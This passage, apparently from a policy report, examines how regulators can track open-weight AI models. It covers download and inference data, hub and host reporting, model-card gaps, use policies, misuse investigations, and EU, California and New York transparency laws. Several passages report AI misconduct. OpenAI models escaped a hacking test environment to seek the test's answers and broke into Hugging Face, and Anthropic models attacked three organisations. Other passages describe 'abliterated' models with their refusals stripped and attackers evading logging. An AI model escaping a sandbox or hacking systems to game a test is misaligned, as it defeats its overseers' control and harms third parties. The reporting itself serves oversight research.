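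The same approach would work badly for an agency that investigates discrimination in hiring or fake sexual images. A model with a few hundred million weights can sort job applications, and an image generator adapted by a hobbyist can produce images of a particular person. Such models are often among the 848,000 in the middle row of the table, and their developers may be individuals unknown to any regulator.

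Overseers also have little time. According to Hugging Face's spring review, interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a single prominent model, came out about halfway through that period.

### What a download count misses

Hugging Face's download count misses copies that people get elsewhere. People in China, for example, can get models from ModelScope, another hub, and anyone can copy a file from a colleague or from a duplicate on another site. Cloud companies keep their own copies and give them to customers without contacting the hub again. The count also doesn't measure how long a model is used, so a hospital that downloads a model once and runs it privately for ten years appears as a single download.

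Download counts are most misleading for services with many users. Under Longpre and colleagues' rule, a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers counts as one download. A student's script that fetches a model every day counts as 365 a year, so a ranking by downloads would put the script's model far ahead.

Traffic on the routing service OpenRouter shows that this happens in practice. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was handling 27.2 per cent of the tokens that went to OpenRouter's ten busiest open models. Lambert and Brand found no matching rise in its downloads on Hugging Face. Meta's Llama models, by contrast, ranked second in total downloads, with 476 million by March 2026, but had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025. DeepSeek had far fewer downloads than Llama but handled 31.1 per cent of the tokens in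 January 2026.

Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's figures but decided against using them. They object that OpenRouter offers a limited choice of models to a limited group of users, and that its figures favour models that people can't easily reach through other services. Lambert and Brand use both sources and conclude that all the available measures of use are strongly correlated. Their examples suggest that this holds for broad trends, such as the rise of Chinese models, but not for individual models or developers.

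Another check, which doesn't rely on platform data, is to look at which models scientists name in their papers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) did this for research on language models. Among the 2026 papers that used a single family of models, 44.0 per cent used an open-weight one, and Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of that open-weight use. This is close to the 56 per cent that Lambert and Brand found in downloads, which makes the overall ranking more believable. But scientists who publish are unusually willing to say which model they used, and their choices may not resemble those of other users, such as call centres or criminals.

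### What hubs and hosts can record

A model hub and an inference host see different parts of a model's life.

| | Model hub | Inference host |
|---|---|---|
| People | Accounts that upload, and accounts that download while logged in | Customers and their payment details |
| Amount of use | Downloads | Requests and tokens |
| Purpose | Whatever uploaders write on their pages | The content of requests, if the host keeps it |
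| Lineage | The parent that the uploader names | The file that the host loaded |
| Blind spots | Everything that happens after the download | Use on other machines, and often the people behind a business customer |

Some developers gate their models on Hugging Face, which may then require users to share their username and email address with the developer before downloading. Models with some form of gate accounted for only about 3.6 per cent of downloads in 2025. An email address is also weak evidence of who someone is, and the gate doesn't apply to people who get a copy from someone else.

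The account behind a download may also belong to a program. Hugging Face now tracks coding agents, AI programs that find and fetch models as part of a task. Anthropic's Claude Code made 44.4 per cent of the agents' requests in July 2026, according to The AI Wire, and nearly a quarter came from programs Hugging Face's dataset did not yet name. Hugging Face can tell that an agent fetched a model, but not necessarily who instructed the agent.

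An inference host has much better evidence of use. It can see how many requests each customer sends, and it can notice if a customer suddenly switches from translating manuals to probing networks. But many customers are companies with users of their own. If a start-up sells a tutoring app and sends its pupils' questions to a host, the host may not know how many pupils there are.

Outsiders can see only a small part of these records. Hugging Face publishes each model's downloads for the past 30 days, and anyone who wants a longer history must save the figures regularly or ask the company. Longpre and colleagues had collaborators at Hugging Face, and Lambert and Brand obtained private data from both Hugging Face and OpenRouter. Much of what the public knows about the spread of open-weight models therefore depends on what these two companies choose to share.

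### The case for making hosts report

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models for download or inference could publish periodic reports on the models' adoption across the economy. Hubs would report the number of downloads, and inference hosts the number of queries or users. This would help with open-weight models because the information would come from the companies that distribute them, and the developers often don't have it. In the 2024 transparency index, developers earned only 15 per cent of the available points for disclosing their models' effects after release, the lowest score for any area.

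Hosts could produce such reports fairly easily because they already count this traffic for their own purposes. In response to the usual objections, Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can publish anything their competitors already know with little harm to their business, and can give more sensitive figures to the government in confidence. In the United States, a company might object that a reporting duty forces it to speak, but courts are more likely to accept the duty if it covers plain facts and isn't too burdensome. Governments could also collect the information themselves, as Britain's competition authority has begun to explore.

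Hugging Face's reviews and OpenRouter's rankings already resemble adoption reports, but they are voluntary, so each company chooses what to count and can stop publishing at any time. Neither company's figures show how many banks or hospitals use a model. To be useful, compulsory reports would need common rules for removing automatic downloads and for crediting copies. Otherwise, regulators would again be comparing shares of 17, 41 and 56 per cent that were calculated in different ways. Inference hosts would also have to avoid counting the same request twice when one service passes it to another.

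Tse, Galeev and colleagues go further in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) and give platforms a role in supervising users. They come from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and from Zhipu. Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer check customers, monitor use or restrict answers. Tse and colleagues conclude that customer checks and monitoring must move to the platforms that distribute models and the companies that run them, which they call the main remaining levers.

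They also argue that hosting platforms "are where oversight actually happens", because researchers, auditors and campaigners go there to find models, model cards and test results. If a model's risks are tolerable only with precautions, they want both developers and hosting platforms to take precautions. For example, a developer could release the model in stages, or a platform could give it only to approved users. After release, developers could watch for new kinds of abuse on similar closed services, since people may be using the open model in the same way. They could also test the derivatives that others publish.

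Zhipu stands to benefit from this argument, because the more responsibility platforms take, the less remains with developers. The argument is still sound for inference hosts, which have a continuing relationship with each customer and can act on what they see. It is weaker for hubs, because a hub could check the identity of everyone who downloads a model and still know no more than it does now about what they do with it.

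Monitoring by hosts should work best for the largest models because few people can run them at home, but this advantage is shrinking. The AI Wire reports that volunteers have converted models with up to about 2.8 trillion weights for llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on the user's own hardware. Anyone with enough money can also rent or buy a server and run the original weights. Tse and colleagues expect the main danger from the largest open models to come from well-resourced groups, which are the users least likely to need a host.

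### Re-uploads, rival platforms and privacy

A platform can enforce rules only on the files it hosts and the customers it serves. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone alters it and uploads the result, so a hub that relies on the labels on its pages will treat many restricted models as free to use. A hub can remove a model that breaks its rules, but 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that repackaged copies remain available from other accounts and registries. Of the applications it studied, 43 per cent mention the registry Ollama, while 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

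The same problem limits what a host can achieve by checking its customers. If one host demands identity documents and a rival doesn't, people with something to hide will go to the rival, as will many who dislike the paperwork. The strict host's records would show less misuse, although the total might not have changed. A reporting duty that covered only the largest platforms would still capture most ordinary use, which is enough to measure adoption but not to find someone who is trying to hide.

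Closer monitoring also reduces privacy, and how much depends on what platforms collect. Bommasani and colleagues expect little conflict over most disclosures but recognise that detailed usage data could be a problem. A host can report that 4,000 hospitals sent two million requests to a model without revealing anything about a patient. To find out whether one of those hospitals was using the model to make diagnoses, someone would have to read the requests or ask the hospital.

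## What downstream users disclose and why many stay out of sight

When a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers, overseers usually find out only if it tells them. Some downstream users have good reasons to disclose their use, but others have stronger reasons not to.

### Four kinds of downstream user

| Downstream user | What they usually reveal | Who learns it | Why they reveal it |
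|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier who publishes | The altered weights, a name and sometimes the parent model | Anyone | They want people to use their model |
| Company that builds a product | What the product does, and sometimes which model it contains | Customers, and overseers who ask | Contracts and reputation |
| Private user | Usually nothing | Perhaps colleagues | Nobody asks |
| Malicious user | Tips on criminal forums, and traces left by mistake | Other criminals, and investigators | To trade advice, or by accident |

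People who publish modified models are the easiest to see, even when they have removed a model's safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the hub had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has stripped out the refusals. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests, and hundreds of abliterated versions still appeared after the release, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

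Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. A model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either purpose. Stokel-Walker also found that the hub had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones up. Even strict enforcement would mostly affect uploaders. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, points out that hubs enforce their rules through user logins, so they have more power over uploaders than over downloaders.

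Companies that build products know much more than they publish. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, notes in his essay *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that the product builder decides which data and tools a model can reach and what the system records. A company's logs can therefore be as informative as a host's, but outsiders rarely see them.

Since the summer of 2026, American companies that use Chinese models have had an extra reason not to disclose it. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), such use is widespread, and US officials have suggested restrictions, disclosure requirements and appearances before hostile congressional committees. In response, 179 AI companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict these models. Signing the letter was safer than disclosing the use of a Chinese model, because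 a signature doesn't reveal which model a company runs.

Private users include hospitals, law firms and hobbyists that run models for their own use. They have no customers or public to inform, and most have nothing to hide. Partnership on AI said it was unclear how much people prefer cloud services to running models locally, so the size of this group is uncertain.

Malicious users hide from overseers but sometimes talk to each other. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found criminals of all skill levels looking into running open models themselves to avoid moderation and account bans and to keep their activities private. Most were disappointed at the time. They put the cost of a useful set-up at $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of attack tools concluded that running models locally was more of a burden than a help.

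That finding soon became outdated. By June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### Why voluntary disclosure understates misuse

Users with the least to hide are the most willing to describe what they do. Because of this selection bias, an overseer who estimates misuse from voluntary disclosures will underestimate it.

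Suppose 10,000 organisations and people use a model and 200 of them, or 2 per cent, misuse it. If a fifth of the lawful users disclose their use, the overseer hears from 1,960 of them. If 1 per cent of the misusers also disclose theirs, through carelessness or honesty, the overseer hears from two. Misuse then makes up about 0.1 per cent of disclosed uses, a twentieth of the true rate. When misuse is rare, disclosures understate it by a factor of roughly the lawful users' disclosure rate divided by the misusers' rate, which is 20 in this example.

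A campaign to encourage disclosure could make the estimate worse. If the share of lawful users who report doubled to 40 per cent and misusers reported no more than before, the overseer would have twice as much data, but the apparent rate of misuse would fall to 0.05 per cent, even further from the true rate.

Voluntary reports show which lawful uses exist, which faults people run into and what a typical deployment looks like. But overseers can't use them to calculate a rate of misuse, however many they collect.

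Evidence from criminal forums also has a selection problem. Check Point Research found that most forum users simply asked AI for malware and got poor results, while skilled attackers left far fewer traces there. It concludes that the extent of skilled attackers' AI use is "almost certainly underestimated". A researcher who relies only on the forums could easily conclude that open models mostly help unskilled criminals.

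### What 500 model cards contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| Document or content | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
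| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

Nearly every popular model has a model card, but the card often contains little safety information. Many cards warn that the model may produce harmful content without describing what the developer tested, how the model failed or what kind of pressure broke its safeguards. A warning that applies equally to two models does little to help a company choose between them.

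Chae and colleagues also counted words related to safety. Terms from their information-security list appeared in 288 cards, terms from their list on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and terms about harmful bias in 183. The first two figures are probably far too high. Both lists include the word "capabilities", so a card that praised a model's translation capabilities would count towards both.

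A model's popularity was almost unrelated to the depth of its documentation. In a regression of keyword counts on downloads, R² was below 0.01, so differences in downloads accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in keyword counts. The developer mattered much more. Model cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while Qwen's contained few.

Keyword counts are a crude measure of depth, and all 500 models were popular, so the result may not hold for the rest of the hub. But it undermines the assumption that wide use pushes developers to document their models properly. An overseer can't take a model's popularity as a sign that its users are well informed.

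The share of models with a use policy depends on whether one counts Qwen's. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its models, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues did not count it. Counting it would raise the share from 21.2 to 40.4 per cent, because Qwen accounts for 96 of the 500 models. Excluding the policy seems right, since someone who downloads a Qwen model and reads everything that comes with it would not learn that the policy exists.

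### Why use policies rarely bind users

An open-source licence grants permission under copyright law. It takes effect without the user's agreement, because the user would otherwise have no right to copy the work. A policy that forbids certain uses normally works as a contract, so the user must accept it or at least have fair notice of it. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), which Chae and colleagues cite, a US appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that a website had merely linked to. Users get even less notice of a policy on a developer's website if the model card doesn't mention it.

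The policy may also contradict the licence. Apache 2.0, which 223 of the 500 models use, grants broad rights to use and modify the work, lists the conditions for passing it on, and doesn't require users to accept further terms. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no room for a separate list of forbidden uses. A developer who adds one is trying to withdraw permission it has already given. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software also rules out such lists, because it forbids discrimination against any field of activity.

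Some developers avoid the contradiction by writing the policy into a custom licence, as Meta does with Llama. Of the 106 models with a policy, 89 have such a licence, and the other 17 are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. A custom licence has a stronger legal basis, but that basis may still be weak, because copyright protects human authorship and a training procedure produces the weights automatically. No precedent settles whether anyone holds copyright in them. If a court decided that nobody does, the developer would have to rely on contract law and would face the problem of notice again.

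Derivatives also complicate compliance with licences. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training other companies' base models on its own model's answers. The distilled models fall under both the MIT licence and the licences of those base models, so users must first work out which rules apply.

Even a perfectly drafted policy would be hard to enforce, because the developer can't see what happens on a private machine. If it learned of a breach, it would still have to identify the user and sue, often in another country. Partnership on AI adds that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that someone would have to pay for enforcement.

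Use policies probably still influence companies with lawyers and reputations to protect. These are also the users least likely to need the rules.

### A safety card, a standard policy and a new licence

Chae and colleagues propose to replace this patchwork with three documents that refer to one another.

The first is a safety card, separate from the ordinary model card. The developer would name the base model and any other model that supplied training data or feedback. The developer would also describe how it trained the model to refuse, including whether people or another AI judged the answers, and report what the model did when testers made harmful requests directly, disguised them as fiction, or escalated over several turns. Test scores would be optional, because Chae and colleagues think a user can't understand a model's safety without knowing which other models shaped it.

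The second document is a standard use policy, which would spare users from comparing every developer's policy. Chae and colleagues chose Meta's policy for Llama 4 instead of drafting one.

The third is a rewritten Apache licence with the policy attached. Anyone who passed on an altered model would have to include a model card saying they had changed it. Anyone who used the model to create or improve another model and then made the result available would have to start the new model's name with the original's. A developer could end the licence of a user who seriously broke the policy.

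These rules would help most with people who publish derivatives, since overseers can check whether a published model has a model card and a name. They might also help with products. Under such a licence, a company in Cursor's position would arguably have had to put Kimi's name in front of Composer 2, unless it had negotiated separate terms, as Moonshot said Cursor had.

The documents would do little to make private users visible. The card passes information from developers to users, and the conditions on copies apply only when someone distributes the model, so a hospital that ran a model internally could follow every rule without telling anyone. A criminal would ignore the policy, and ending the licence of someone unidentified has no practical effect.

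Chae and colleagues recognise that enforcement would be difficult and suggest measures that don't depend on courts. Hubs could require users to acknowledge the safety information before downloading, and other users could report abuse. Hubs could also favour well-documented models in their listings and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. These measures all apply on the hub, so they would miss anyone who got the file elsewhere or who downloaded it and never uploaded anything.

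The safety card could also help attackers, because it has fields for the method that best defeats the model's safeguards and the effort required. A careful company would use that information to add its own protection, but an attacker could start with the method named on the card. Attackers can often find such methods anyway, so the risk justifies leaving out working instructions but not hiding that the weakness exists.

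Time is a more ordinary obstacle. The template has eight main sections and dozens of boxes, and many of the publishers Ajibode and colleagues surveyed already lacked the time to document their models fully. Chae and colleagues warn against overloading developers, but their own template could overload a hobbyist. They have not tested whether the scheme reduces misuse and leave that question to future research.

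### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in private

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events.

The security team first tried to read the log with the help of leading closed models, which it accessed through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, work out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the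 usual days. None of the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, left the company's systems.

GLM-5.2 was a natural choice, since CAISI had judged it probably the strongest open-weight model for software engineering and cyber tasks in an assessment eight days earlier. But neither CAISI's tests nor Hugging Face's download counts could have shown that a company was using it to investigate a break-in. Zhipu had no way of knowing either, and there was no hosting provider that could have seen the activity. The public learned of this use only because Hugging Face chose to disclose it.

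Even if an overseer had obtained records of the requests, those records might have been misleading, because stolen credentials and working attack code look much the same whether the sender is cleaning up after a break-in or planning one. The closed models' safeguards had failed to distinguish the two. To recognise the use as legitimate, an overseer would have needed to know who was asking and why, which is easier to learn from the user than from the requests.

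Hugging Face also had unusual reasons to speak. It had to contact any customers whose data the attacker had reached, and its business depends on people wanting open models. Fortune (2026) observed that the choice of a Chinese model drew more attention than the attack, and The Stack called the disclosure "a striking public admission" for a company based in New York. Many other companies would have weighed that publicity differently. A bank, for example, might have reported the break-in without naming the model. This one disclosure therefore shows that such private use happens, but not how often.

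### Confidential use and the case for reporting

Some users need confidentiality. Hugging Face's log, for example, contained credentials that might still have worked, and every outside company that received a copy would have been another place they could leak from. Hospitals and law firms have the same concern about patient and client information.

Confidentiality can also protect downstream users from attack. If a bank announces which model screens its payments, a fraudster can download the same model and practise getting past it. A public register of which models each company uses would give attackers a list of targets.

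The argument for reporting is that users learn things that nobody upstream can. A developer can test a model for months and still not know that it gives dangerous advice when a particular clinic connects it to patient records. If the clinic doesn't report the problem, other clinics may repeat the mistake. Hugging Face's own report usefully advised other security teams to choose and check, before an attack, a model they can run themselves, so that they aren't locked out during one.

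Partnership on AI recommends secure channels for reporting incidents, anonymised contributions to shared collections such as the AI Incident Database, and regular reports that give only totals. It recognises that channels work only if people know about and trust them, and that even anonymised reports can raise privacy concerns.

The two sides disagree much less about incidents than about routine use. After an incident, a user can name the model and version and describe the failure without mentioning patients or clients. Such a report reveals little private information, and an overseer could use it to warn others. If the model's name is commercially or politically sensitive, the user could give it to the overseer in confidence.

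Registering all private use is much harder to justify. It would burden hobbyists and hospitals, an overseer could not check whether the register was complete, and criminals would not sign up. Companies whose products have many users are better candidates for a duty to report regularly. An overseer can find them, they make the decisions that Buytaert describes, and they often keep logs already.

### What misuse investigations have found

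Investigators have good evidence that attackers use open models, but they usually identify the specific model through luck or with help from a company that has records.

An accident gave Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, an unusually clear view of one attack campaign. A Chinese-speaking attacker was directing an AI agent through a messaging app when the agent opened a file server in the wrong folder, exposing the attacker's settings and session logs to the internet. Unit 42 learned from the logs that the attacker had used DeepSeek for most of the automated work. Without the accident, Unit 42 might have seen the attacks but never learned which model the attacker used.

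The attacker reached DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own API, so this was misuse of an open-weight developer's hosted service, and DeepSeek could have kept records of it. The attacker also used American tools, hid that traffic behind a proxy and turned off local storage of responses for OpenAI's Codex. Unit 42 found no Codex conversations on the exposed server and could not verify how the attacker had used it. OpenAI could see more than Unit 42, and confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that, before Unit 42 contacted it, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on their own machine and deleted the logs, no company could have supplied the missing records.

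The break-in at Hugging Face is an even plainer example. The company had the full log and expert help, but when it published its report, it could not tell whether the attacker's model was hosted or was an open-weight model without restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and they had escaped the test environment to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's security team had found the unusual activity in the company's own systems.

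Records help only if somebody looks at them in time. Just Security notes that OpenAI did not notice the break-in as it happened, and that Anthropic did not notice when its models attacked three other organisations. But both companies could eventually work out what their models had done. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise uses information from Google's Gemini service and its own investigations of break-ins to report on attackers' use of AI.

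Investigators often can't tell from the results of an attack whether AI was involved. Check Point Research at first attributed VoidLink, a sophisticated malware program, to a coordinated team. Development files left unprotected by its creator later showed that one person had built it with a commercial AI coding tool, producing more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Fingerprinting a model by its answers is little help here because investigators can't query an attacker's private model.

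Press reports can hide this uncertainty. In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since handing routine work to AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* included TeamT5's caution that it could not always identify the model used, although DeepSeek's models were generally popular. The OECD's incident monitor, which builds its entries from news coverage, filed the story as *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026). Its summary, labelled AI-generated, attributes the increase to DeepSeek and omits the caution. The Center for AI Safety summarised the same findings from a Bloomberg report. Someone counting incidents could easily mistake these three accounts for independent evidence about DeepSeek, although they all rely on TeamT5.

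The word "open-source" causes similar confusion. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that gives a model tools and carries out the model's commands. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so an overseer can't tell from the description alone whether open weights were involved.

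Published cases overrepresent careless attackers and those who use hosted models, because these are the ones investigators can identify. A count of such cases therefore can't show whether criminals prefer open or closed models. Hosted models could dominate the count only because their developers keep better records.

An investigator who traces an attack to the computer running the model may find that the computer's owner is another victim. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models other people have left exposed to the internet, then uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The owner of such a machine could answer every question honestly without knowing who had been using the model.

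## What transparency laws require of open-weight developers and modifiers

Most disclosure about open-weight models has been voluntary. Laws in the European Union and California now require some of it, and a New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws place nearly all duties on the organisation that trained the base model. The people who modify, host or run the model have very few obligations to regulators, although they are often the only ones who know what happens to it after release.

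### What the EU requires and what open models escape

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly enough computation to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. Most downloads from Hugging Face are of smaller models, which these rules probably don't cover.

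Providers have four basic duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out as the law stood on 27 July 2026.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Does it apply to exempt open models? |
|---|---|---|
| Document how the provider trained and tested the model, with the results | The AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities, on request | No |
| Describe the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build it into their own AI systems | No |
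| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No set recipient | Yes |
| Summarise the content used for training | The public | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, information about the model's design, and instructions for using it, all under a free and open-source licence. The training data and code can stay private, so an open-weight model under the Apache or MIT licence can qualify.

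A developer can lose the exemption through its licence. The Commission rules out licences that allow only non-commercial use, forbid redistribution or require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. It accepts narrow safety terms if they are proportionate to the danger and don't single out groups of users. The model must also be free of charge. The developer may sell optional support, but the Commission treats collecting personal data as a kind of payment unless the developer uses the data only for security. A company that requires users to share their email addresses to download a model from Hugging Face, then adds the addresses to a marketing list, could therefore lose the exemption.

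### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. According to the text of Article 51 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can designate other models.

The provider of such a model must meet all four duties in the table. It must also test the model, including by deliberately attacking it; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and keep the model secure. Much of the security duty becomes pointless once anyone can download the weights. Incident reporting is also harder, because the developer of an open-weight model can report only the incidents that others tell it about.

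Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well over the threshold. Many developers don't publish this figure. The AI Office can demand it, but other overseers have to estimate it from the number of weights and the amount of training data. Developers often keep the amount of data secret too.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, request fixes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not remove copies people have already downloaded. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law, amended parts of the Act, but the official text shows no change to Article 53, so the open-source exemption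 still applies.

Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta still has the same legal duties. A company that doesn't sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the law, and the Commission warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Regulators could therefore see more of Meta's private documents than of a signatory's.

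### When a modifier becomes a provider

Fine-tuning someone else's model rarely makes a person its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Its *General FAQ* gives the same threshold and describes such cases as exceptional.

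Suppose a developer trained a base model with 10²⁵ operations. The threshold for a modifier is then

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Now suppose a company fine-tunes the model with 10²¹ operations. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token, so this would be enough to train a model with 27 billion weights on about six billion tokens. That is a great deal of text for a fine-tune, but it comes to only 0.03 per cent of the threshold:

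10²¹ ÷ (3.3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 0.0003

The company would need more than 3,000 such runs to reach the threshold. Nearly all of Qwen's 170,000 derivatives are presumably far below it too, so these rules require no documents from the people who made them.

Composer 2 is a rare exception. Cursor says its own training of the model used about three times the computing power behind Kimi K2.5, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it is presumably a provider and must publish a summary of the data it added. It would not have to describe Moonshot's data, because a modifier has to document only its modification. But a modifier that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model also takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

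A base developer that keeps its compute secret can create paperwork for modifiers, because the threshold for becoming a provider can then be much lower. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the base model's compute must use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the base model has systemic risk. For example, if a developer published that it trained its base model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a modifier could use up to 2 × 10²⁴ without becoming a provider. If the developer didn't publish that number, the limit could fall to about 3.3 × 10²², which is 60 times lower.

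Compute is also a poor measure of how much danger a modification adds, since training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes very little of it. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a change that used little compute was significant. However, it expects few modifiers to qualify for now, and it could hardly supervise every hobbyist who shares a modified model on Hugging Face.

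The Commission leaves responsibility for small modifications with the original provider. It argues that the provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change a model's systemic risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. An open-weight developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations should therefore assume in its risk assessment that somebody will remove the model's refusals.

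Hubs have no obligations under these rules merely for hosting a model, because the provider is the developer who uploads it. But a company that builds on a model can become the provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution and the company sells its product there anyway. The company would then have to summarise training data it may never have seen.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them, so companies have good reason to follow them.

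### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Llama 3.1 falls below this threshold, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Each of these frontier developers must publish a short report, which can be a model card, when it releases a new model. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the developer.

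The law requires much more of developers that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning dangers such as an AI-assisted weapon or an autonomous cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of these risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large developers, so a smaller company that published nothing would break the law but could not be fined under it.

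California's transparency law has no exemption for open-weight models. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes posting the weights. A person who fine-tunes another company's frontier model appears to be covered only if their own training uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law recognises four kinds of incident, two of which hardly apply to a downloaded model. One is death or injury caused by unauthorised access to the weights or unauthorised changes to them, but an open licence usually authorises both access and changes. Another is a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's monitoring, but an open-weight developer doesn't monitor the copies on other people's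 machines. The other two, harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or injury, could involve an open-weight model, but its developer might never discover them. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the law doesn't require downstream users to do so.

An older California law may matter more to people who publish derivatives. According to the bill's official summary, developers must post documentation about their training data before making a generative AI system available to Californians, and the rule also covers substantial modifications.

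New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same thresholds as California and requires nearly the same publications. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement of their owners and contacts with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

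New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities, but not open weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes wording, agreed when Hochul signed the bill, that would have let a developer describe the limits of its own knowledge when reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party. The amendment doesn't include that wording, but a large developer may still argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, and the new office can write further reporting rules.

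### The federal review

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reported that an earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing.

Officials previewed the resulting framework on 4 August to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and did not clearly define either condition. The framework also stated that nothing in it restricted open models after release.

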